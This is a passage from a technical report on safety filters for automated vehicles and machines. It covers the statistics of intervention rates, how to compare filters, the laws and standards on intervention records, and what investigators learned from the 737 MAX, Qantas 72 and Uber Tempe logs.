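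Independence fails most obviously between consecutive cycles. When the car approaches a wall, the filter may alter ten cycles in a row, so the 40 altered cycles in the worked log form only four episodes. Four episodes in 100 seconds give an estimate of 144 an hour, with a 95% range of 39 to 369. Treating the 40 cycles as separate events would give a 95% range of 3.0% to 5.4% of cycles, which overstates the precision. Episodes can also cluster, for example if they all happen at the same junction, and then the uncertainty is even wider.

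### Comparing two filters

Engineers can compare filters fairly by running the saved states and proposed actions from one log through each filter. For example, when the car is two metres from the wall, the projection filter changes its command, while the switching filter lets it through unchanged.

This replay compares the filters fairly only one cycle at a time. If the projection filter brakes early, the car arrives at the next cycle in a different state from the one in the log, and a learned controller would then propose a different action. So a replay can show which filter would intervene in a given situation, but not how often each would intervene if it were running on the car.

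Comparing filters requires each one to control the machine from the same starting conditions, preferably with the same random disturbances. Zhong and colleagues gave every configuration the same proposer and random seeds, but used statistical tests that assume the episodes are unrelated. In those tests, the learned ranking with the filter completed significantly more tasks than the filter alone, but not significantly more than the ranking without the filter. They acknowledge that a test on matched pairs of episodes might settle the second comparison. Matching removes much of the noise because both versions are tested on the same hard cases.

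The choice of measure can still decide the winner. Suppose the car starts from the same state under each filter and the controller asks for +0.5 throughout. Over the first two seconds:

| | Projection, k = 1 | Switching, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time altered | 100% | 82% |
| Average correction while altering | 1.1 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Total correction | 2.2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

The switching filter intervenes for less of the time but makes a larger total correction. A designer who wants a smooth ride may care about the size of the corrections, while one who wants to preserve the controller's freedom may care more about how much of the time the filter intervenes.

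### When the rate becomes a target

If a company rewards its engineers for a low intervention rate, they can lower the rate without improving the controller. They can raise k from 1 to 3, so that the projection filter no longer changes the command at two metres from the wall. They can stop counting changes below 0.05, which removes three quarters of the altered cycles in the worked log from the count. They can also add easy operating time, such as another 900 seconds in an empty car park, which would cut the rate from 144 episodes an hour to 14.4. The incentive to do this is stronger when the company must report its totals to a regulator or wants to publish them.

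Holding engineers accountable only for crashes is no better, because they will tend to make the filter more cautious, and people may switch off a filter that interrupts them too often.

Miller and colleagues found that utilisation can change greatly depending on how the switching rule is trained, even when the untrusted controller stays the same. In their cruise control experiments, utilisation was 5.6% when they rewarded the rule for keeping the car in the right place behind the leader, and 65.3% when they rewarded it for using the untrusted controller. The average distance to the leader was similar, at 11.6 and 12.3, and neither version broke the safety rule in 100 runs.

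The higher target did no visible harm because the training also included a very large penalty for a violation:

penalty = r_max / (γ^T · (1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, T is the number of steps in an episode, and γ is a discount that makes each step count slightly less than the one before. With r_max = 1, T = 150 and γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 424, while the most reward the rule could collect is 200. Even after discounting, the penalty for a violation on the last step would cancel all of that reward. An optimal rule would therefore never accept a violation to increase utilisation. Training does not always find the optimal rule, so Miller and colleagues also tested each trained version and chose only from those that had been safe.

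Companies rarely have an equivalent of that penalty. A looser filter lowers the intervention rate immediately, but the crash it makes more likely may not happen for years. As a precaution, a company can score the controller with a fixed reference filter, which checks the saved proposals but does not control the machine. Loosening the working filter then does not directly improve the score, though the machine will visit different states and the proposals will change with them. The company can also require anyone who reports a lower rate to report the filter's version and settings, the smallest margins and the known missed detections for the same period.

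## Which laws and standards already require such records?

Most of the main rules on vehicles, trains, process plants and AI systems require part of an intervention record, but none requires a full one. The partial records are meant to show who was driving, what happened in a crash or how often a safety system acts.

For automated cars, UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer and brake for the driver within a motorway lane, and the draft UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving in general. US law sets requirements for event data recorders, which save data from the last seconds before a crash. It also requires many railroads to use positive train control, which brakes a train if the driver fails to obey a limit. Refineries and chemical plants use IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic shutdown systems. The European Union's Machinery Regulation and AI Act contain logging requirements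 that do not apply yet.

The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a record | Proposed action kept beside the applied one? | How long | Who may read it | Totals reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force | Listed events, including emergency manoeuvres and suppressed driver input | No | National law decides | National law decides | No count of interventions |
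| Draft UN Regulation 185, not in force | Listed events, plus triggers such as collisions | Not mentioned in summaries of the guidance | Apparently several months for detailed data | Anyone with legal access, through a publicly standardised interface | Makers report serious occurrences |
| US event data recorders, in force | A crash | The driver's use of the pedals, but not an automated controller's command | Until a later event overwrites it, unless an airbag fired | The owner, or others with consent, a court order or another legal exception | No |
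| US positive train control, in force | Every enforcement adds to a total; the locomotive records continuously | Partly, in the locomotive's recorder | 48 hours, or a year after a reportable accident | The railroad and federal investigators | Yes, every quarter |
| IEC 61511, in use | Each demand on a safety function | No | The plant operator decides | The operator and visiting inspectors | Only inside the company |
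| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Safety decisions by certain software | Not specified | One year | National authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified | At least six months | The companies involved, and authorities on request | No, but providers report serious incidents |

### Cars that drive themselves

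*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every car with an approved lane-keeping system to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty list.

The recorder adds an entry when the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, and when it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. When the system suppresses an input, it acts as a safety filter with the driver as the controller, and it may do so only if the input would create an imminent risk of collision.

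Each entry records the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, the time to the nearest second and a way to identify the software version. It need not include the driver's steering input or the steering the car applied instead. An outsider could therefore establish that the car overrode the driver at a certain second, but not by how much or whether the danger was real. This fits the recorder's purpose under the regulation, which is to determine "interactions between the ALKS [lane-keeping system] and the human driver".

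Milder interventions may leave no entry. The regulation defines an emergency manoeuvre as a response to a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry 100 metres away needs to brake at 4.5 m/s² (30² ÷ 200) to stop in time. If a filter overrides the planner and brakes that hard, the event is not an emergency manoeuvre. If the lorry is 80 metres away, the car needs to brake at 5.6 m/s², so the override counts as an emergency manoeuvre.

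The regulation leaves data retention and access to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, sets a retention period of six months for the record it requires of who was in control, or three years after an accident. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car will keep it.

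The draft Regulation 185 goes further. UN News (2026) reported its approval in June and described duties to record safety-relevant data and to monitor how the vehicles perform in service. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN regulators also approved a parallel global technical regulation, but countries must first decide whether to bring it into their own law, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

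According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the new recorder should store a time-stamped entry for events such as activation or a fallback response. Around a trigger such as a collision, it should also continuously record the vehicle's motion and sensor data. A proposed amendment, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

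With these data, an investigator could see what the car did and much of what its sensors detected. The summaries do not list the planner's own command, which the investigator would also need to tell whether the filter improved that command or made it worse.

Records matter more under this regulation than under a conventional vehicle standard. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, approval will depend less on pass/fail tests and more on the maker's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service. Makers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They will have to include a successful intervention only if it meets the definition of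 such an occurrence.

### Crash recorders

US law does not require carmakers to fit an event data recorder, but any recorder they fit in a car or light truck must meet a federal standard. A sharp change in speed or an airbag firing triggers the recording, so when a filter prevents a crash, the recorder usually saves no data about it.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or from 10 readings of each quantity to roughly 200. The change follows a study that Congress ordered in 2015. After carmakers and an engineering committee petitioned against the timetable, the requirement now phases in over four years from September 2028 (Federal Register, 2026). The share of a manufacturer's vehicles that must comply rises from 25% in the first year to all of them from September 2031 (TÜV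 Rheinland, *USA*).

The longer recording could show a series of small corrections before a crash. But the standard requires readings of the car's speed and a human driver's use of the accelerator and brake. If software was driving, there may be no record of its commands.

A UN proposal comes closer to requiring records of interventions. UN Regulation 160 covers event data recorders outside the United States, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes planned amendments under which recorders would capture interventions by advanced safety systems. In a related document on GlobalAutoRegs, an automatic emergency braking demand would be enough to trigger the recorder, so a car that braked itself to a safe stop would save data even without a collision. Countries would phase in the change between September 2031 and September 2033.

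Regulation 160, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the recorder to store a sensor failure, so an investigator can distinguish a broken sensor from a reading that the recorder lost.

### Trains

Positive train control compares a train's position and speed with the limits ahead. If the driver does not slow down in time, the system applies the brakes. Railroads call this an enforcement, and each one is an intervention episode.

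Railroads must report how often their positive train control systems enforce a limit on a train. They also report the enforcements that can reasonably be assumed to have prevented an accident, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) notice *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*. Before a 2021 rule change, the reports covered only failures, according to an FRA summary of that change. In 2025 the FRA repealed its own twice-yearly reporting requirement, but only because a federal statute already requires the same report every quarter.

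The FRA form covers the events on each stretch of track and, on a separate sheet, the scale of operations there, so an analyst can calculate a rate. None of the other rules in the table gives outsiders both a count of interventions and a denominator.

The count of prevented accidents is less reliable because it depends on the railroad's judgement about what would have happened, and a railroad that wants to show its system's value has a reason to overcount. The total number of enforcements doesn't depend on that judgement, but it will fall if drivers learn to brake earlier, even if the system stays the same.

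The quarterly report is not enough to explain a single enforcement, but a separate rule on locomotive event recorders provides some of the missing detail. On newer locomotives, the recorder must store throttle position and brake applications, and make it possible to tell whether the driver or an onboard computer applied the brakes. The UN and US car recorders do not guarantee that an outsider can make this distinction. To check whether an enforcement was necessary, an investigator would also need the train control system's record of its position estimate, speed limits and predicted braking distance.

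### Process plants

In a refinery, a separate safety system may close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, whatever the ordinary control system commands. IEC 61511 uses the term "demand" for each time the safety system has to act. The standard requires operators to compare the actual demand rate with the rate engineers assumed when they designed the safety function.

Suppose the engineers assumed one demand every ten years, and the safety function fails on one demand in 100. They would expect an accident once in 1,000 years:

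0.1 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

If the plant's log shows one demand a year, the expected accident rate is ten times higher, even though the safety function works as designed. The operator then has to find out why the demands are so frequent, or install a more reliable safety function.

The same comparison would work for other safety filters. An engineer who assumes that a filter will have to prevent one crash per 1,000 hours can write that number into the safety case and check it against the log. The engineer can then tell how high an intervention rate is too high for that filter, which the rate alone doesn't show.

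IEC 61511 is a standard, not a law, although many regulators treat it as good practice. It is meant to help the operator manage the plant, so it does not give outsiders a right to the data or require the log to include the ordinary controller's command each time the safety system is supposed to act.

### What the European Union will require

A clause in the EU's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring intervention records. As adopted in 2023, it covers autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve, such as a robot with a learned controller. Software that performs a safety function in such a machine must allow data on its "safety related decision-making process" to be recorded. The machine must keep these data for a year, and a national authority can request them only to check whether the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements.

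A safety filter's decision is part of that process, and anyone explaining the decision needs to know what action the controller proposed. But the clause lists no fields, so a manufacturer could argue that recording a margin and a yes-or-no result is enough. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed the AI Act this summer, also amends the Machinery Regulation. Robot makers should check the amended text before relying on the 2023 wording.

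The AI Act's logging duty is broader. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

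These articles apply to few of the machines that use safety filters. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 2(2) exempts products covered by a list of other EU laws from most of the Act's duties, including all three logging articles. The list includes the laws on cars, trains and civil aircraft. The logging duty can still apply to a medical device, such as an insulin pump with a learned controller, or to AI that protects a water or electricity supply.

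A filter in one of these products may also fall outside the definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer from its input how to produce an output. A learned monitor fits that definition better than a filter that compares a margin with a fixed threshold. If only the controller counts as an AI system, its log could contain every action it proposed without the actions that were applied.

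The European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other product laws give equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. This power does not extend to the deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26, but a deployer can keep only the logs that the system produces.

None of the three articles applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new application dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

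Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes both as serving Article 12. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out requirements and a common information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith reported in early June that it had just reached the final draft stage, and an undated ISO page lists it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production work left. The second, CEN-CENELEC's European standard *prEN 18229-1*, has been out for comment since 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027.

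The European draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to require robot makers to save the original command before the filter corrects it. Unless a sector standard adds that requirement, an outsider with an Article 12 log may be able to reconstruct everything or almost nothing, depending on what the provider chose to include.

### Should the law require fuller records?

The best reason to require more is that most existing road records focus on crashes and switches between human and automated driving. They contain little about the times a filter prevented a crash, which are more common and could reveal a failing controller before anyone is hurt. Companies can voluntarily keep fuller records, but outsiders then depend on each company's choice of fields and cannot compare fleets.

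Industry groups object most strongly to the cost. CLEPA, the European car parts suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would inflate cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This is a fair concern about images. At 20 uncompressed images a second, each 0.92 MB, the 14 seconds around one trigger take up 258 MB, while the car's numerical records for the same period take up 0.28 MB. Even if the car stored the numbers for every cycle and drove for an hour a day, six months of records would fill only 13 GB. Crash-proof memory and the engineering work cost more than the storage itself, but the law could require numerical records for every intervention and images only for collisions.

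The carmakers' and suppliers' groups, OICA and CLEPA, also object to sensitive triggers. Their *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that a lorry must store for months. They prefer a detected collision, with an optional additional trigger. A collision trigger would work for investigating crashes, but it would discard records of successful interventions along with those of harmless braking. A trigger linked to the filter would avoid both problems by responding to a difference between the proposed and applied actions instead of to how hard the vehicle brakes.

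The privacy objection is strongest for images, which show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded, and for exact times and places, which reveal where someone went. The draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets people see on the vehicle's display when the system was on or off, but restricts access to the timestamps to comply with data protection law. An engineer can check most filter decisions from the distance to the obstacle and the time since start-up alone, so the recorder can keep the date and location separately for investigators with legal authority.

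Trade secrets are harder to separate from the useful data. The proposed actions show how a planner behaves, and the filter's parameters show how cautious its designers were. An outsider who wants to recompute a decision also needs the filter's software. Protecting these secrets is a good reason to keep full records from competitors, but not from accident investigators. A regulator could examine the records under a duty of confidentiality and run the software on the manufacturer's premises. It could then publish only totals, as rail regulators can do with enforcement counts.

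Companies may also fear that the records will be used against them in court. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that DSSAD data could be used to settle liability, although this was not the recorder's main purpose. The data can also clear a manufacturer. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, lists flags that show whether the automated system was in control and whether it had asked the human to take over.

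Without a legal duty to record, companies that fear liability have an incentive to keep fewer records. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But manufacturers only have to disclose evidence they have. A manufacturer whose filter never saved the proposed actions has no record of them to disclose, while a more careful competitor has to hand over a complete log. Requiring all manufacturers to keep a minimum set of records would remove that advantage.

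## What can an investigator learn from intervention records?

After a crash, an investigator with a full intervention record can test four explanations. The controller may have proposed a dangerous action, the filter may have used a wrong state estimate, the filter's correction may have come too late or done harm, or the actuators may not have carried out the command. Several can be true at once. If the filter works, a dangerous proposal can't cause a crash by itself, so an investigator who finds one still has to explain why the filter let it through.

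### Four explanations for one crash

Suppose the car hits the wall, and the recorder saved only the applied action and the moment of impact. The file contains an acceleration of +0.5 m/s² until one second before impact and full braking from then on. The car has a switching filter, which should brake when the safety margin h falls to 0.05. All of these stories fit the file:

- The filter was off. The controller itself asked for +0.5 and then braked too late.
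- The position sensor overstated the distance to the wall by 15 centimetres. The filter braked one metre from the wall at 1.5 m/s, but the car needed 1.125 metres to stop.
- The sensor was right, but the filter acted 67 milliseconds late.
- The filter acted on time, 1.15 metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s, but the brakes delivered only 0.7 m/s² instead of 1.

| Explanation | Fields that test it | What they would contain | What the applied action alone leaves open |
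|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposal | Proposed action; filter mode | Requests for +0.5 close to the wall | Whether the controller or the filter chose each command |
| Wrong state estimate | State estimate, its age and uncertainty; a separate measurement | A position 15 cm from the true one | Where the filter placed the car |
| Late or harmful correction | Proposed and applied actions; margin; times; filter version and settings | Braking 67 ms after the margin reached 0.05, or an applied action worse than the proposed one | Whether the filter was slow, or spoiled a good command |
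| Disobedient actuator | Applied action; actuator feedback | A command of −1 and a measured −0.7 | How hard the car really braked |

It is easiest to start with the actuators and work backwards:

1. Compare the measured acceleration with the applied action. A gap points to the actuators.
2. Recompute the applied action from the recorded state, using the same filter version and settings. A mismatch points to the filter's software or timing.
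3. Compare the state estimate with a source that does not share the filter's sensors, such as the crash site. Otherwise, a common-cause failure can make a wrong estimate look right.
4. Judge the proposed action against the corrected state.

If the first three checks find nothing wrong, the filter did what its designers specified. The investigator should then look for a hazard that no constraint covered.

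### Pilot or software? The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both planes had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Moving the stabilizer to raise or lower the nose is called trimming. Pilots can trim the aircraft with electric switches or by turning a wheel in the cockpit.

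The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains how MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, a computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches. But if the reading was still above the threshold five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

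Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. MCAS issued its own trim commands alongside the pilots' instead of checking theirs, so it was not a safety filter as defined here. It also did not check whether its own commands would lead to a safe state.

The Lion Air recorder held 1,790 parameters from 19 flights. It stored the automatic trim commands, the pilots' electric trim commands and the stabilizer's position separately. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. The stabilizer moved in response to both. Near the end, the pilots' inputs became shorter than the automatic ones, and the stabilizer moved almost to its full nose-down position.

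These data rule out an actuator that failed to follow commands and show that the crew's trim commands opposed the software's. From the stabilizer's position alone, investigators could not have told whether MCAS was counteracting the pilots or the pilots were trimming erratically.

The recorded data also helps locate the source of the error. The left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by about 21° throughout the flight. The previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, helps identify which reading was wrong. The readings differed by the same amount, and the left stall warning was active all the way. An aircraft can hardly complete a flight on the verge of a stall, so the left reading was probably the false one. The recorder contained no fault flag from the unit that processed the left reading on either flight, so a log of fault flags alone would have missed the error.

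On the Denpasar flight, the recorder also captured automatic commands that did not move the stabilizer. KNKT interprets this to mean that the crew had cut power to the trim motor. Later the stabilizer moved without any electric command, which indicates they were turning the wheel by hand. A broken motor could also leave a command without movement, so it helps to record the position of the cutout switches.

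The Ethiopian data contain the same pattern. According to an account published by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the first automatic command lasted nine seconds. The pilot pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force and then trimmed up electrically. A second automatic command came five seconds after he stopped trimming, and a third came about five seconds after the crew's next inputs. These gaps match the delay built into MCAS, which is further evidence that MCAS issued the commands.

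The third command did not move the stabilizer. The preliminary report, as quoted in the magazine Australian Aviation, found four automatic commands but only three movements, and said that the crew had used the cutout switches. The Independent reports that the pilots restored power after failing to trim by hand, which would explain why the fourth command took effect.

An investigator cannot tell from trim data how hard the trim wheel was to turn. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ Operated by Ethiopian Airlines* (2022) covers assessments of the wheel in a simulator and on a test rig. Investigators also could not tell from the Lion Air recorder why the sensor was wrong, so they examined the equipment at the workshop that had repaired the sensor. They also fitted a deliberately misaligned sensor to another 737 MAX and found that an installation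 test in the maintenance manual would detect such an error.

### False readings on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's ATSB, one of the aircraft's three air data units had started sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reports. A milder command followed nearly three minutes later.

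The function that acted, flight-envelope protection, overrides the pilots' commands when the aircraft seems close to a limit such as a stall. It resembles a switching filter more than MCAS does. But it runs in the same computers that carry out the pilots' ordinary commands, so engineers can't verify it on its own as a separate, simpler component.

Here, a wrong state estimate led to a harmful correction. The aircraft had three air data units, so investigators could identify the false source by comparing them. The ATSB established in an interim report that the other two had continued to work correctly. It also found two other cases in which an air data unit had malfunctioned in a similar way, neither of which led to a sudden pitch-down. A false reading therefore did not always cause a harmful correction, and investigators had to find out what was different about this flight.

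The computers usually rejected false values, but their algorithm could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, according to a passage of the final report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. A slow recorder can easily miss such a pattern, since one that samples once a second has only a one-in-five chance of catching a spike that lasts a fifth of a second. It is safer to record the value that the filter used in every cycle.

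Investigators never learned why the unit produced the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's conclusion that a "rare type of internal or external trigger event" probably started them. Airbus could still redesign the algorithm to withstand the spikes, because the investigation had established how they led to the command.

### Suppressed braking in Tempe

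On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US investigators' final report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software inferred | What happened |
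|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | "Vehicle" or "other" by turns, not in the path | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, not in the path | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the path | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the path | The software suppressed braking for one second |
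| 0.2 | 40.5 | The same | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The human operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the state estimate was wrong. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the history of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross.

The late response came from a rule called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software withheld braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and expected the operator to take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

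This rule held back an emergency response instead of correcting a dangerous command, so it was not a safety filter. It was also part of the driving software, not a separate component that engineers had verified. The Volvo's factory emergency braking was closer to a filter, because it would brake if the driver did not brake or steer away after a warning. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two radar systems might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

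The log of planned actions shows that the car slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph for a right turn on its route, before the software recognised an emergency. Without the log, this might look like a response to the pedestrian. Even with this unusually detailed log, investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took control, because of a slight communication delay.

Because Uber supplied the data, investigators checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo's own modules and found them consistent. Tamper-evident records would not have made this check unnecessary. The check could not confirm what Uber's software had inferred about the pedestrian, and the module for the disabled emergency braking system had recorded nothing about that system's operation.

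Investigators also checked the operator's account and the car's video against other evidence. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and her phone had been streaming a television show. The video made the road look darker than it was. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights would have let an attentive driver see the woman.

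The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Investigators could not have ranked these causes from the log alone, because the ranking depends on what each layer of protection should have done.

### Uses that do not need a crash

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft landed safely after a flight in which its recorder logged the same 21° difference between its angle-of-attack sensors. It took off again the next morning. Engineers who read records from trips that end safely have a chance to find such a fault before it causes a fatal accident.

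Investigators can use intervention records to check the assumptions in a safety case. The safety argument for MCAS's repeated activation relied on the assumption that pilots would use the electric switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. Data from the last minutes of the Lion Air flight contradict this. Engineers can test assumptions about sensor errors, calculation times and brakes in the same way.

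Suppose the car's filter assumes braking of 1 m/s², but the log contains stops at only 0.9 m/s². From 1.5 m/s, the car needs 1.25 metres to stop instead of 1.125. This 12.5-centimetre error exceeds the filter's 2.5-centimetre buffer, so engineers must change the model or repair the brakes.

Records can also count against an assumed failure rate. Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. If a safety case had put the rate at one in a billion hours, the chance of seeing even one case in that time would be

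1 − e^(−0.028) ≈ 2.8%.

An engineer would have good reason to doubt the assumed rate. But the evidence is slightly weaker than it looks from the number alone, because people tend to do this calculation only after something has gone wrong.

Investigators can use saved proposals to detect a controller's decline while the filter is still preventing crashes. Suppose the car approaches the wall 1,000 times in spring and 1,000 times in autumn, under the same conditions. The controller makes 10 dangerous proposals in spring and 40 in autumn. If the filter fails to stop one dangerous proposal in 1,000, the expected crash rate rises from one per 100,000 approaches to one per 25,000. But the chance of a season without a crash falls only from 99% to 96%, so a company that counted only crashes would probably miss the decline. Intervention rates may show it, if engineers judge both seasons' proposals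 by the same fixed test.

Before they install a new filter, engineers can also replay old proposals through both versions and examine the cycles where the results differ:

| | New filter passes the proposal | New filter changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter passed it** | No difference | Did the old filter miss a danger, or is the new one too cautious? |
| **Old filter changed it** | Was the old correction unnecessary, or does the new filter miss a danger? | Is the new correction better? |

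The log should include known failures so that new algorithms can be tested on them. For example, a redesigned algorithm for the A330 should reject the false spikes that the old one accepted. This test is reliable because it checks only the algorithm's immediate response to saved inputs.

### What would have happened without the correction?

To judge whether an intervention was necessary, an investigator must estimate what would have happened without it. They can't read this directly from the log, because the correction changed the states and proposals that followed.

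Suppose the car is two metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s. The controller proposes +0.5, and a projection filter applies −0.417. A second later, the log places the car 76 centimetres from the wall at 0.94 m/s. Without the filter, the car would have kept accelerating until the controller decided to brake, and the log can't show when that would have been. The outcome depends on the investigator's assumptions:

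| When the controller would have braked fully | Brakes deliver 1 m/s² | Brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| After 0.1 s | Stops 65 cm short | Stops 35 cm short |
| After 0.3 s | Stops 17 cm short | Hits the wall at 0.5 m/s |
| After 0.4 s | Hits the wall at 0.4 m/s | Hits the wall at 0.8 m/s |
| Never | Hits the wall at 2.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 2.1 m/s |

With good brakes, a difference of a tenth of a second in the controller's assumed reaction time changes the conclusion about whether the correction prevented a crash. The investigator can narrow the range of plausible reaction times by running the same version of the controller in a simulator, starting from the recorded state. If the controller has internal memory or makes random choices, the investigator needs to restore those too. It is sensible to test the simulator first by feeding it the commands the car carried out and comparing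 the resulting path with the logged one. Even a good match doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate for harder braking or higher speeds than the log contains.

The same problem limits tests of a new filter. If the old filter passed the +0.5 and the new one applies −0.417, the two paths differ by half a centimetre after a tenth of a second and by 20 centimetres after a second. By then, the old proposals no longer match the states that would occur under the new filter.

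The Tempe log shows how much the assumptions can matter in a real case. Suppose Uber's software had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact instead of suppressing the response. The logged speeds place the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. A rough calculation gives these impact speeds, if the braking could reach at most 7 m/s²:

| How fast the braking builds up | Impact speed |
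|---|---|
| No emergency braking, as happened | 39 mph |
| 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | 35 mph |
| 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash | 23 mph |
| Instantly | 18 mph |

Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have made little difference to the speed. The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more, and earlier recognition of the pedestrian would have mattered most. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes themselves.

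Volvo simulated what its disabled emergency braking would have done before the crash, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the car. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

The figure for the three collisions is also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. The system could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph. The planned slowdown for the turn may explain some of the gap.

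Uber ran its own simulation with newer software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent it. Both companies had an interest in a favourable result, but independent evidence supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A physical test doesn't require a model of the car's sensors and brakes, but the dummy can't react to a braking car as a person might.
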